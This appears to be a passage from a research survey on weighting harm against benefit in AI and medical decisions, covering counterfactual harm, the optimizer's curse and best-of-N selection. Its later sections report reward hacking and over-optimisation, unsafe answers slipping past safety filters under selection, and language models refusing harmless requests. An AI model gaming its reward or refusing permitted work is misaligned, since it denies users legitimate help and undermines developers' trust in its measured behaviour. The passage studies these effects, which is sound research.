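*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. The model beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold. These conditions explain why the damage from misjudging risk depends on the threshold. Overestimation adds low-risk patients to the flagged group, which does the most damage when the threshold is high. Underestimation leaves out high-risk patients,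 which does the most damage when the threshold is low.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same failures in real models. One version of the Framingham score overestimated heart risk in British patients and did worse than treating no one at thresholds of about 20% and above. They also built a model to predict whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign. They built it on data from 150 Norwegian men and tested it on 315 men in Indiana, where its predictions were too extreme (b = 0.53). It did worse than classifying everyone as positive at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than classifying no one as positive between 65% and 90%. Recalibrating it on the Indiana data removed both failures, though a correction fitted and tested on the same patients will tend to look good.

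In the simulations, better ranking and a threshold close to the event rate each gave some protection. A designer who puts a very high weight on harm usually has a threshold far from the event rate, because the required chance of success is then far above the average.

### Language models' estimates of harm

In *Expected Harm*, Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals track both the severity of a harm and its likelihood. They defined expected harm as severity multiplied by the chance that a user could carry out the act. They used execution cost, meaning the expertise, equipment, time and legal obstacles involved, as a proxy for that chance, assuming that acts with a higher execution cost are less likely. A language model labelled the execution cost and severity of each request in Sorry-Bench, a set of harmful prompts, and people checked a sample of the execution cost labels.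 The researchers then measured how often a model complied at each combination of execution cost and severity.

At a given severity, a calibrated model should refuse low-cost requests most often, because their harm is more likely. Chen and colleagues found the opposite at the middle level of severity, where an open-weight OpenAI model complied with 34% of requests in the lowest cost category and none in the highest. In this sense, the model gave more effective weight to unlikely harms than to likely ones. Compliance rates alone cannot show whether it misjudged likelihood or ignored it. With so few severity levels, the high-cost requests may also have been more severe than the low-cost ones within the same level.

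Models' direct estimates of likelihood look better where researchers can check them. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models predicted how often an AI agent would succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks, given the results of other agents, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Predicting real-world harm is harder because such closely comparable cases are rare. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared models with human experts on the parts of a ransomware risk model. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but their estimate of total risk may still have been too low. When a harm estimate multiplies several factors, small errors in one direction compound. If five factors are each a fifth too low, the result is about a third of the true value.

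Asking many models does not remove a bias they share. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, while human experts did not converge. The models' agreement may reflect similar training data as much as knowledge of the risk.

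Putting an estimate into words can add another error. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models use probability words with the same structure as people do but with a different calibration, so a model with accurate internal probabilities could still mislead its reader.

Most evidence on severity concerns whether models detect harm, which is easier than measuring it. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model's severity scores identified 91.5% to 95.2% of the counselling replies that experts judged harmful. The experts gave only a yes or no, so the test could not show whether a reply scored 4 was twice as bad as one scored 2. People may also disagree about how severe a harm is. When 100 people rated 150 prompts for *PluriHarms* (2026), they disagreed most about prompts of intermediate to high harm.

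Models also misjudge benefit, often by overrating their own chance of success. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports that five models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. If a model rates a 60% chance of success as 80%, it puts the odds at 4 instead of 1.5, so a nominal weight of 3 acts as about 1.1. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that a modest drop in overconfidence led to a large drop in risky decisions, because the models were otherwise averse to risk.

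Medical advice may show the opposite error. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they said and harm from what they left out. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for the first and 1.13 for the second, and Claude Opus, which also did the grading, averaged 0.16 and 0.79. Either a high weight on harm or a low estimate of how much patients gain from a full answer would produce this gap. Caution is a poor explanation for Llama 4 Maverick's results, though, because it averaged 0.60 for harm from what it said as well as 2.28 for harm from what it left out, the highest omission score of the six.

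## Harm that no amount of data can pin down

Researchers can correct a biased estimate of harm if they can measure the true harm in enough cases. Under one common definition of harm, they can't measure it, because they would need to observe two outcomes for the same person, and only one of them happens.

### Harm compared with a default

Suppose a patient takes a drug and dies. To judge whether the drug harmed the patient, we need to know what would have happened without it. Richens and colleagues build this comparison into their definitions. They first choose a default action, such as giving no treatment. Let U be the person's utility, a number for how well things turn out for them, and let U₀ be what it would have been under the default. Then

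harm = max(0, U₀ − U) and benefit = max(0, U − U₀).

For each person, benefit minus harm is U − U₀, so expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility.

To make a system more cautious than this, Richens and colleagues have it maximise the harm-penalised utility

U − λh,

where h is the harm and λ is the degree of harm aversion. Utility already counts each harm once, so with the penalty harm counts 1 + λ times, and the trade-off weight w is 1 + λ.

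They illustrate this with two drugs for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% of patients recover. The first drug never harms anyone, since the patients who die after taking it would have died without it. The second kills some patients who would have lived without it, and these make up 10% of all patients if the drug is equally likely to kill those who would have recovered and those who would have died.

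If a life counts as 1 unit, the first drug has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and the second has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Both drugs score 0.3 at w = 1, but at w = 3 the second drug's score falls to 0.1 while the first's stays at 0.3. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer the first drug, which an objective based only on recovery rates cannot explain.

### What a trial leaves open

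A randomised trial gives a drug to some patients, chosen by chance, and withholds it from the rest. A large enough trial of either drug would show that 80% recover with it and 50% without it. But each patient is in only one of the two groups, so nobody sees how a treated patient would have fared untreated. Let h now be the share of patients who die with the drug and would have lived without it. The trial then tells us this much:

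| | Would live without the drug | Would die without the drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives with the drug | 0.5 − h | 0.3 + h | 0.8 |
| Dies with the drug | h | 0.2 − h | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The trial supplies the totals, and many values of h are consistent with them. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.2. The benefit is the share of patients whom the drug saves, 0.3 + h, and the score is

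(0.3 + h) − wh = 0.3 − (w − 1)h.

| Weight w | Score if h = 0 | Score if h = 0.1 | Score if h = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

At w = 1 the unknown h drops out, so the trial determines the score. Above w = 2.5 even the sign of the score is undetermined. A larger trial would reduce the sampling noise in the two recovery rates, but h could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

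The assistant that answers questions about medicines has the same problem if its default is to decline. Its developers could have it answer a random half of the people who ask and decline the rest. Comparing the two groups would show that the average net gain from an answer is 8 units, but not whether that is a benefit of 10 minus a harm of 2 or a benefit of 13 minus a harm of 5. The margin is 8 − (w − 1)H, so at w = 3 the assistant should answer if the harm H is below 4 and decline if it is above 4.

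Measurements that predict outcomes can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. In the first group, 90% recover without the drug and 98% with it. In the second, 10% recover without it and 62% with it. The overall rates are still 50% and 80%. But the drug can kill at most 2% of the first group, because only 2% die after taking it, and at most 10% of the second, because only 10% would have lived without it. The upper limit on h falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and the score stays positive for any weight below 6.

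Assumptions can narrow it too. Frail patients probably do worse than others both with and without the drug. If so, h is at most 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the break-even weight is at least 4. Sawant and Stensrud object that no experiment can test such an assumption, because it is about how one patient's two outcomes are related.

A statistical model can produce a single figure for harm only by relying on an assumption that the data cannot confirm. Richens and colleagues fitted a model to trials of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, at different doses. As λ, the weight on harm, rose from 0 to 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. Choosing a dose below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect. The model assumes that the random part of a patient's symptoms would have been the same at every dose. The trials cannot confirm this,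 so the 90% figure is less certain than the 2% figure.

### Choosing when harm has only bounds

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, give the general form of the problem. Let g be the value of saving a patient, l the loss from killing one who would have lived, and c the cost of the treatment. For patients with given characteristics, treating is better than not treating by

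g × (rise in survival) + (g − l) × (share harmed) − c.

A trial can estimate the rise in survival but not the share harmed, which the formula multiplies by the difference between g and l. If g and l are equal, this unknown term disappears. Otherwise it remains, whether the designer gives harm more or less weight than benefit. If treatment has no cost, dividing the formula by g gives the score from the drug example, with w = l/g.

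The share harmed cannot exceed the survival rate without treatment or the death rate with it. If treatment lowers survival, the share harmed is at least as large as the drop. Even perfect data would leave a range of possible values, which statisticians call partial identification.

To choose within that range, Ben-Michael and colleagues use minimax rules, which keep the worst possible loss relative to some other policy as small as possible. The choice of that other policy matters a great deal. In the drug example, with w above 1, there are three versions:

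- Compared with treating no one, the rule treats only if the score is not negative at the highest possible harm. It stops treating above w = 2.5.
- Compared with a policy that knows the true harm, the rule stops treating above w = 4. At w = 3, treating could lose at most 0.1 and withholding treatment could lose 0.3, so the rule treats. At w = 5 the corresponding losses are 0.5 and 0.3, so it does not.
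- Compared with treating everyone, the rule treats whenever the drug raises average survival, however large the weight.

Two hospitals could therefore agree on w = 3 and on all the trial results, yet choose different policies because one measures its losses against treating no one and the other against what it could achieve with perfect knowledge. When the data can only put bounds on harm, setting w does not fully determine how cautious a policy is.

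Ben-Michael and colleagues also simulated trials of 100 to 10,000 patients, where they could see both outcomes for every patient. They measured how far their rule fell short of a policy based on the true harm. The shortfall kept shrinking as the trials grew when harm and benefit had equal weights, but with unequal weights it stopped shrinking at a level that depended on the weights.

They then applied the method to right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the artery to the lungs to diagnose a patient's condition. The procedure can guide life-saving treatment but can also kill the patient. Their data covered 5,735 intensive-care patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. After adjusting for differences between patients, they estimated that it raised the 30-day death rate by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Patients were not randomly assigned to the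 procedure, so the estimate also depends on whether the recorded characteristics account for how doctors chose whom to catheterise.

They varied w from 0.5 to 2. Their simplest rules gave the procedure to patients whose estimated chance of surviving two months was below a cut-off, with a separate cut-off for patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. At w = 1, the cut-off was 50% for most patients, and patients with a do-not-resuscitate order never received the procedure. As w rose, the cut-off in the rule judged against never using the procedure fell until nobody received it. As w fell, the rule judged against always using the procedure gave it to almost everyone without a do-not-resuscitate order and most people with one, although the procedure did harm on average.

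The bounds were wide for more detailed rules based on ten clinical variables. If almost everyone had the procedure, up to 30% of patients could die who would otherwise have lived. The true share must be at least about 4.5%, because survival falls by that much on average. If almost no one had it, up to 25% could die whom it would have saved. Under the rule for w = 1, the procedure could harm up to 6%, and about 18% could die for lack of it, but the expected death rate was lower than at either extreme. Moving away from w = 1 therefore raises the expected number of deaths in exchange for a lower upper bound on one of the two kinds of death.

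### Putting the caution into the outcomes

Sawant and Stensrud argue against counterfactual harm altogether. Their invented tuberculosis example has three options and six possible outcomes, from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, a cure with side effects and a cure without them.

| Option | Outcomes | Average value, scale A | Average value, scale B | Average value, scale C |
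|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 keep latent disease | 3.5 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 extensively drug-resistant, 1/2 cured with side effects | 3.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 multidrug-resistant, 1/6 cured without side effects | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

A doctor might change treatment whenever a patient is at least as likely to gain as to lose. Between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients are better off with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/2 and 2/3 are better off with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 are better off with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. The doctor would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

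At a weight between 1 and 2, the trials leave the switch to weak antibiotics as undecided as the switch to strong ones.

The circle arises because the doctor's rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. It cannot arise if we measure harm in utility, as Richens and colleagues do, and set w at 1 or more. A switch then passes the rule when the gain in expected utility exceeds (w − 1) times the harm. Gains in utility add up over two successive switches. The harm from going directly to the final option is at most the sum of the harms from the two steps, because anyone who loses overall must have lost at least that much along the way. So if both steps pass, the direct switch passes too.

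The rule still favours the default option. Scale A gives the six outcomes the values 1 to 6, so all three options average 3.5. At any w above 1, the rule would keep whichever of the three was the default.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to give each outcome a value and choose the option with the highest average. Someone who especially fears death can give it a very low value instead of putting a separate weight on harm. A trial can supply everything else, and the ranking is never circular. But someone has to choose the values, and the ranking is sensitive to them. Strong antibiotics come first when the outcomes are valued at 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 (scale B), but last when they are valued at 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 (scale C). Sawant and Stensrud note that suitable values could produce any ranking of the three options while keeping the outcomes in the same order.

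Ben-Michael and colleagues had already pointed out that this approach, which places values on outcomes, cannot distinguish a patient whom the treatment killed from one whom it failed to save, since both took the treatment and died. Letting the value depend on the treatment as well as the outcome does not help, because every death after a given treatment still counts the same.

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome. Under mild conditions, there is always some change in the environment after which a system with that objective chooses a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another available action would do at least as well for the person with less harm. The proof constructs two environments in which each action leads to the same outcomes equally often,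 but for different people. The objective ranks the actions identically in both environments, but the less harmful action differs, so the system must choose a needlessly harmful action in one of them.

The same construction also limits their method, because a system could collect outcome data forever and never determine which of the two environments it was in. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that calculating the harm requires a causal model, and suggest using the upper bound on harm when no model is available. This ensures that the system is cautious enough, but in the drug example the bound is 0.2 for both drugs. The system would therefore score them equally and miss the difference that the definition was meant to capture. It could distinguish them only with knowledge of how the drugs work, such as evidence that the first is inert when it fails.

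A designer who sets w above 1 because the worst outcomes are very bad would do better to give those outcomes lower values, because trials can then settle the choice. But if the reason is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, no set of values for outcomes will express it, and the designer has to work with bounds or defend a causal model.

In some settings the counterfactual outcome is observable. Richens and colleagues describe an AI assistant that manages an $80 investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade, because shrinking or cancelling the investment reduces the variance and the trade does not. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers the expected return. If its trades are too small to move the market, the assistant can also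 see afterwards what the untouched investment would have earned. Richens and colleagues note that simulations allow the same comparison, since a programmer can rerun the same events with a different action.

### Which default, and whose harm

Even when both outcomes are known, the amount of harm depends on the default it is measured against. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They instead compare the outcome with a default level of utility and consider every alternative action. Since effective drugs exist, they take recovery as the default in the two-drug example. The first drug then harms 16% of patients, because 20% die after taking it and four fifths of those would have survived on the second drug. The second drug harms 20%. The first is still less harmful, but by 4 percentage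 points instead of 10.

Richens and colleagues reply, in effect, that the default depends on the question being asked. If a doctor has a duty to give the first drug, the default is to give it, so withholding it can cause harm, whereas the default for a passing stranger with no such duty is to do nothing. This fits how people usually talk about harm, but it means that a designer who sets w must also choose a default, and that choice can change the verdict as much as the weight does.

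Beckers and colleagues also question the practice of adding up expected harm across people. Suppose two policies each cause 1 unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms only members of a disadvantaged group, and the other harms people at random. The total harm is the same, but most people would object more to the first policy. They suggest adding a penalty whenever the average harm to a group named in advance exceeds the population average by a set amount. If harm is counterfactual, a trial may give only a range for each group's average harm, so it may be impossible to tell whether the penalty applies.

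## Why choosing the best-looking option understates its harm

Suppose a designer has settled on a default, and every estimate of benefit and harm is right on average. A system that picks the best-scoring of many options will still tend to underestimate the harm of its pick, because an option is more likely to score best if its harm has been underestimated.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that if someone estimates the value of several options without bias and always picks the highest estimate, the chosen options will on average turn out worse than estimated. Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, with independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with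 ten, according to their figures as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). With thirty options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, while its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error. Since the truly best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages zero or more. The proof requires unbiased estimates, but the errors don't have to be independent or follow a bell curve.

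The size of the disappointment does depend on such details. Options of equal value are the worst case. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced that figure to a faulty simulation, so the disappointment shrinks less than they first reported when the options differ in value. Errors that all the options share also make the disappointment smaller. If an oil company overestimates how much oil a field holds, every plan for developing the field looks too good, but the error does not favour one plan over another.

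### Selecting on a weighted score

The same thing happens when the score is benefit minus weighted harm. Suppose 100 options each have a true benefit of 30 and a true harm of 6, with independent estimation errors that have standard deviations of 3 for benefit and 1 for harm. At a harm weight of w = 5, every option is truly worth zero. The estimated margins have a standard deviation of √(9 + 25) = 5.83. The highest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best-looking option appears worth 2.51 × 5.83 = 14.6 on average.

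Elementary probability shows how much of this comes from misjudged harm. Of the variance s², the harm term contributes w²σH², so on average it accounts for a share w²σH²/s² of any error in the margin. Dividing by w converts that part back into units of harm. For the best-looking option the error in the margin averages 2.51s, which gives

average understatement of harm = 2.51 × wσH²/s.

| Weight w | Margin overstated by | Benefit overstated by | Harm understated by |
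|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 3.9 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 50.7 | 1.1 | 2.48 |

At w = 5, the system estimates the harm of its chosen option at 3.85 on average, when the true harm is 6. At w = 1, selection mostly favours options whose benefit was overestimated, and at w = 20 it mostly favours options whose harm was underestimated. The understatement can't exceed 2.51 standard errors, however large the weight.

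Correlated errors can cause the chosen option's harm to be overstated instead of understated at small weights. If the errors in benefit and harm have a correlation of 0.5, the harm is overstated by about 0.5 at w = 1, because options with overestimated benefits tend to have overestimated harms too. At w = 5, it is still understated by 2.0.

Searching through more options also makes wrong verdicts more likely. Suppose each option's true harm is 7, so at w = 5 every true margin is −5 and the system should refrain. With a single option, noise flips the verdict about 20% of the time. With 100 options, at least one will almost certainly look worth doing, and the best-looking one will have an estimated margin of 9.6 on average.

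### When the options really differ in harm

All the options in this example are equally harmful, so choosing among them cannot reduce harm. Where true harm varies, a larger weight also selects options that really are less harmful. Which effect is larger depends on the reliability of the harm estimates, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences and not from noise. If true harms have a standard deviation of τ, then

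reliability = τ² / (τ² + σH²).

The chosen option's estimated harm is usually below the group average. With normal distributions, the reliability is the share of that gap that is real, and the rest is error. The other numbers in the table are from the example, with an average true harm of 6.

| Reliability | True harm of choice, w = 1 | Estimated harm, w = 1 | True harm of choice, w = 5 | Estimated harm, w = 5 |
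|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 5 increases the understatement in every row but never makes the chosen option more harmful. At a reliability of 0.8, it halves the true harm. So in this model the curse makes the forecast of harm too low without making the choice worse. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar distinction between predicting how a selected option will perform and limiting how far it falls short of the best option. A system that must pick one of the 100 options only needs to choose well, but the forecast also matters if the system may choose none of them or if its developer reports the chosen option's harm.

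Hu and Tang (2026) derived the same split in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* and checked it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and Hu and Tang compared the versions' scores on a small set of test questions with their scores on questions not used to choose the winner. With 16 test questions, 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over the round's average was real, depending on the setting.

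In full runs, which reused the same questions every round, the final version's score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They measured accuracy, but a developer can apply the same method to harm by measuring the chosen option's harm again on data not used to choose it. This requires extra testing, and it corrects the forecast but does not improve the choice.

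### Searching against learned scores

AI developers run searches like this deliberately. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system returns the one that scores highest on a reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers. Reinforcement learning takes the search further by repeatedly adjusting the language model towards answers that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it over-optimisation when optimising for the score first improves performance on the true objective and then makes it worse.

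Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the pattern in 2022. The score they optimised kept rising, while a second score, which was meant to represent the truth, peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that this second score came from another reward model used in place of human judgement. Researchers soon looked for ways to stop the search early or restrict it, including constraints proposed by Moskovitz and colleagues in 2023. *PIRA* (2025) says that such constraints limit the problem but often leave some of the model's potential unused.

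A longer search can lower the true value of the choice if the worse options are also harder to measure. The normal model above cannot explain this decline, because with equally noisy estimates a longer search never lowers the true value. Suppose half the options are as before, with a harm of 6 and a standard error of 1, and the other half have a harm of 8 and a standard error of 3. At w = 5, their true margins are 0 and −10. With one option of each kind, the system picks the worse one 27% of the time. With 50 of each, it does so about 95% of the time, because nearly all the highest scores come from the noisier half.

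*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N sampling as a contest between the highest-scoring right answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. When scores are normally distributed and those of wrong answers vary much more than those of right answers, a larger N can lower accuracy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a related result, in which stronger selection goes from useless to harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme true values.

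Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed the decline directly by checking answers against the correct ones instead of scoring them with a second reward model. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small Llama model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 candidate answers. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

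Safety filters can fail in the same way. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that generate N answers, discard those a learned filter classifies as unsafe, and return the remaining answer that a reward model scores highest. Suppose 1% of the model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer could. The chance of returning one of them is at least 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. A filter with a very low average error can therefore fail almost every time when N is large. The risk is much lower if the reward model doesn't give higher scores to the unsafe answers that pass the filter.

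Training against a safety score had a milder result in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). The study used Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, and rewarded two language models for keeping that probability low on harmful requests. Before training, Jev had confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers in a test set and had never confidently flagged a harmless one. Training could therefore have pushed the models towards the kinds of harm Jev missed. Measured by a separate safety model, the amount of harm Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 training runs, clearly in seven of them. In most runs, though, harm that Jev confidently passed made up a larger share of the remaining harm, because training removed the harm Jev detected more quickly.

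A fairly reliable harm estimate should produce this pattern, in which there is less true harm but a larger share of what remains goes unseen. The form of the reward also mattered. When the researchers replaced Jev's probability with a pass-or-fail reward set at 50%, confidently passed harm rose in both runs.

Combining several rewards does not prevent the problem. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weighted sum is as open to exploitation as a single reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for short ones learned to give brief guesses. It solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58.1% when the researchers credited brevity only in correct answers. Lowering the weight on the secondary reward delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight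 that was safe for one model size failed for another. The collapse happened because short answers were much easier to produce than correct ones. Estimation error was not the cause, since a program can count words exactly, so a developer who sees one component of a score rise while another falls cannot assume that the first is mismeasured.

### Averaging several estimates

One remedy is an ensemble, a group of models that score the same answer. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure uncertainty in reward models. Averaging their scores reduces the error that selection can exploit, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the average error of J equally noisy models as

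σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J,

where ρ is now the average correlation between two models' errors. In their tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. In the example with 100 equal options, four independent harm estimates would cut the understatement at w = 5 from 2.15 to 0.80. Four estimates worth 1.5 independent ones would cut it only to 1.65.

The models' disagreement is a poor guide to the error that remains. If they all miss the same harm, they will agree, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of their scores alone can detect this, so some outside measure of the truth is necessary. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that such shared errors are common in safety models. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had passed, whereas independent errors would have produced about 3.

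Afrin and Shihab also compared an ensemble of five scoring models with single ones on mathematics problems, using each to choose among 32 answers. The ensemble reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's score by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points. No other way of combining the scores, such as penalizing disagreement or taking the lowest score, clearly beat the plain average. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the comparison had little power to distinguish the methods.

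Ensembles also require more memory and computing time. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models took up about 90 GB. Ten small scoring layers on one shared model took up only 9.34 GB, but reward models built this way are likely to share errors.

### Using a cautious estimate of harm

A designer can also score each option on an upper estimate of its harm, such as the estimate plus κ standard errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) does this with an upper bound on average learned cost. Smith and Winkler instead proposed pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand.

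If all the options are equally uncertain, the allowance lowers every score by the same amount, which can stop the system from acting but cannot change which option ranks first. It can change the ranking when some options are harder to measure than others. In the example with two kinds of option, a κ of about 1.1 makes the best-looking options from the two halves score equally on average. With 1,000 options instead of 100, κ has to be about 1.9, so an allowance that is large enough for a search over few options can be too small for a search over many.

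Yu and colleagues tested a version of this on rewards. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual and its score doubtful. On the mathematics problems, subtracting this error from the reward raised accuracy when choosing among 512 answers from 71.5% to 81.1%, and took about as much extra computing as the reward model needs. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 to 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. On the varied reasoning tasks, accuracy was 22.1% using the penalty alone and 11.0% using the penalty and reward together, so the reward model's score was making the choice worse there.

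Caution of this kind counts against anything unfamiliar, including harmless answers. It also acts as a larger weight on harm. In the medicines example, adding two standard errors doubles the average harm estimate. At w = 3, that is enough to make the assistant wrongly refuse more often than not, even though it has only one answer to consider and so no selection bias to correct.

An upper estimate also relies on the system's uncertainty being high where it is likely to be wrong. Jev was at least 93% confident that each of the 30 harmful answers it passed was safe, so an allowance based on its own uncertainty would have been small for those answers. Trusting Jev only above 99% confidence would have reduced such misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of harmful answers, but a second judge would have had to check 63% of all answers instead of 19%. The second judge might not have helped much. When Lee and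 colleagues gave several language models 10 harmful answers from training that Jev had confidently passed, none caught more than one.

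## What goes wrong when the weight on harm is very large

A designer who distrusts a system's estimates of harm can raise the weight on harm instead of correcting the estimates. Much of the added penalty then falls on harmless acts. Most measures of harm can't go below zero, since nobody can suffer a negative number of injuries. When the true harm is zero, any error in the estimate must therefore be an overestimate, which the weight multiplies.

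### Noise about harmless acts

Suppose an act has a benefit of 5 and does no harm. Its margin is 5 at every weight w, so refusing it is always a mistake. The system's reading of the harm has a normal error with a standard error of 1, and the system records negative readings as zero. It refuses when the reading is above 5/w. At w = 2 this threshold is 2.5, and the system refuses about 0.6% of the time. At w = 20 the threshold falls to 0.25 and the refusal rate rises to 40%. With a single reading, the refusal rate cannot pass 50% at any weight, because half the readings are recorded as zero.

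Recording negative readings as zero makes no difference when the system considers a single harm, because it would act whether the reading was negative or zero. It matters when the system adds up many possible harms. Positive and negative errors would mostly cancel in the sum, but once negative readings count as zero, only the positive errors remain, and they average about 0.4 standard errors per harm. The false total therefore grows in proportion to the number of harms, while its random spread grows only with the square root of that number.

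Suppose the system checks for 25 separate harms, none of them real, and the readings have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.2. If the system kept the negative readings, the total of all 25 would have a standard error of 1, and the refusal rates would be the same as for the single reading.

| Weight w | Refusals if negative readings are kept | Refusals if negative readings count as zero |
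|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 19% |
| 3 | 5% | 70% |
| 5 | 16% | 97% |
| 20 | 40% | over 99% |

A system does worse when it considers more possible harms. With 50 imagined harms, the false total averages 4 units, which cancels the whole benefit at a weight of 1.25. Averaging several readings helps only if the system averages them before setting negative values to zero. Otherwise the average keeps the full excess, however many readings go into it.

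Lists of possible benefits have the same floor, so at w = 1, equally long and equally noisy lists of harms and benefits would produce excesses that cancel on average. At a weight of about 13, as in the moderation system by Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, an excess in estimated harm counts about 13 times as much as an equal excess in estimated benefit, although a weight fitted to data may already allow for some of this. The excess shrinks quickly as the true harm rises above zero. In the medicines example, where the harm is two standard errors above zero, the excess is less than 0.01 units. This error therefore affects almost exclusively requests that are harmless or nearly so.

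### How often language models refuse harmless requests

Current models seldom refuse harmless requests on older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) measured six models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Counting only unanimous refusals, the models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest and at most 1.7% of those in two similar sets, OKTest and CoCoNot. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of the requests in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless requests, and 59.7% to 98.4% of those in sets of harmful requests. FalseReject was designed to provoke refusals, so its figures are little help in estimating how often ordinary users are refused.

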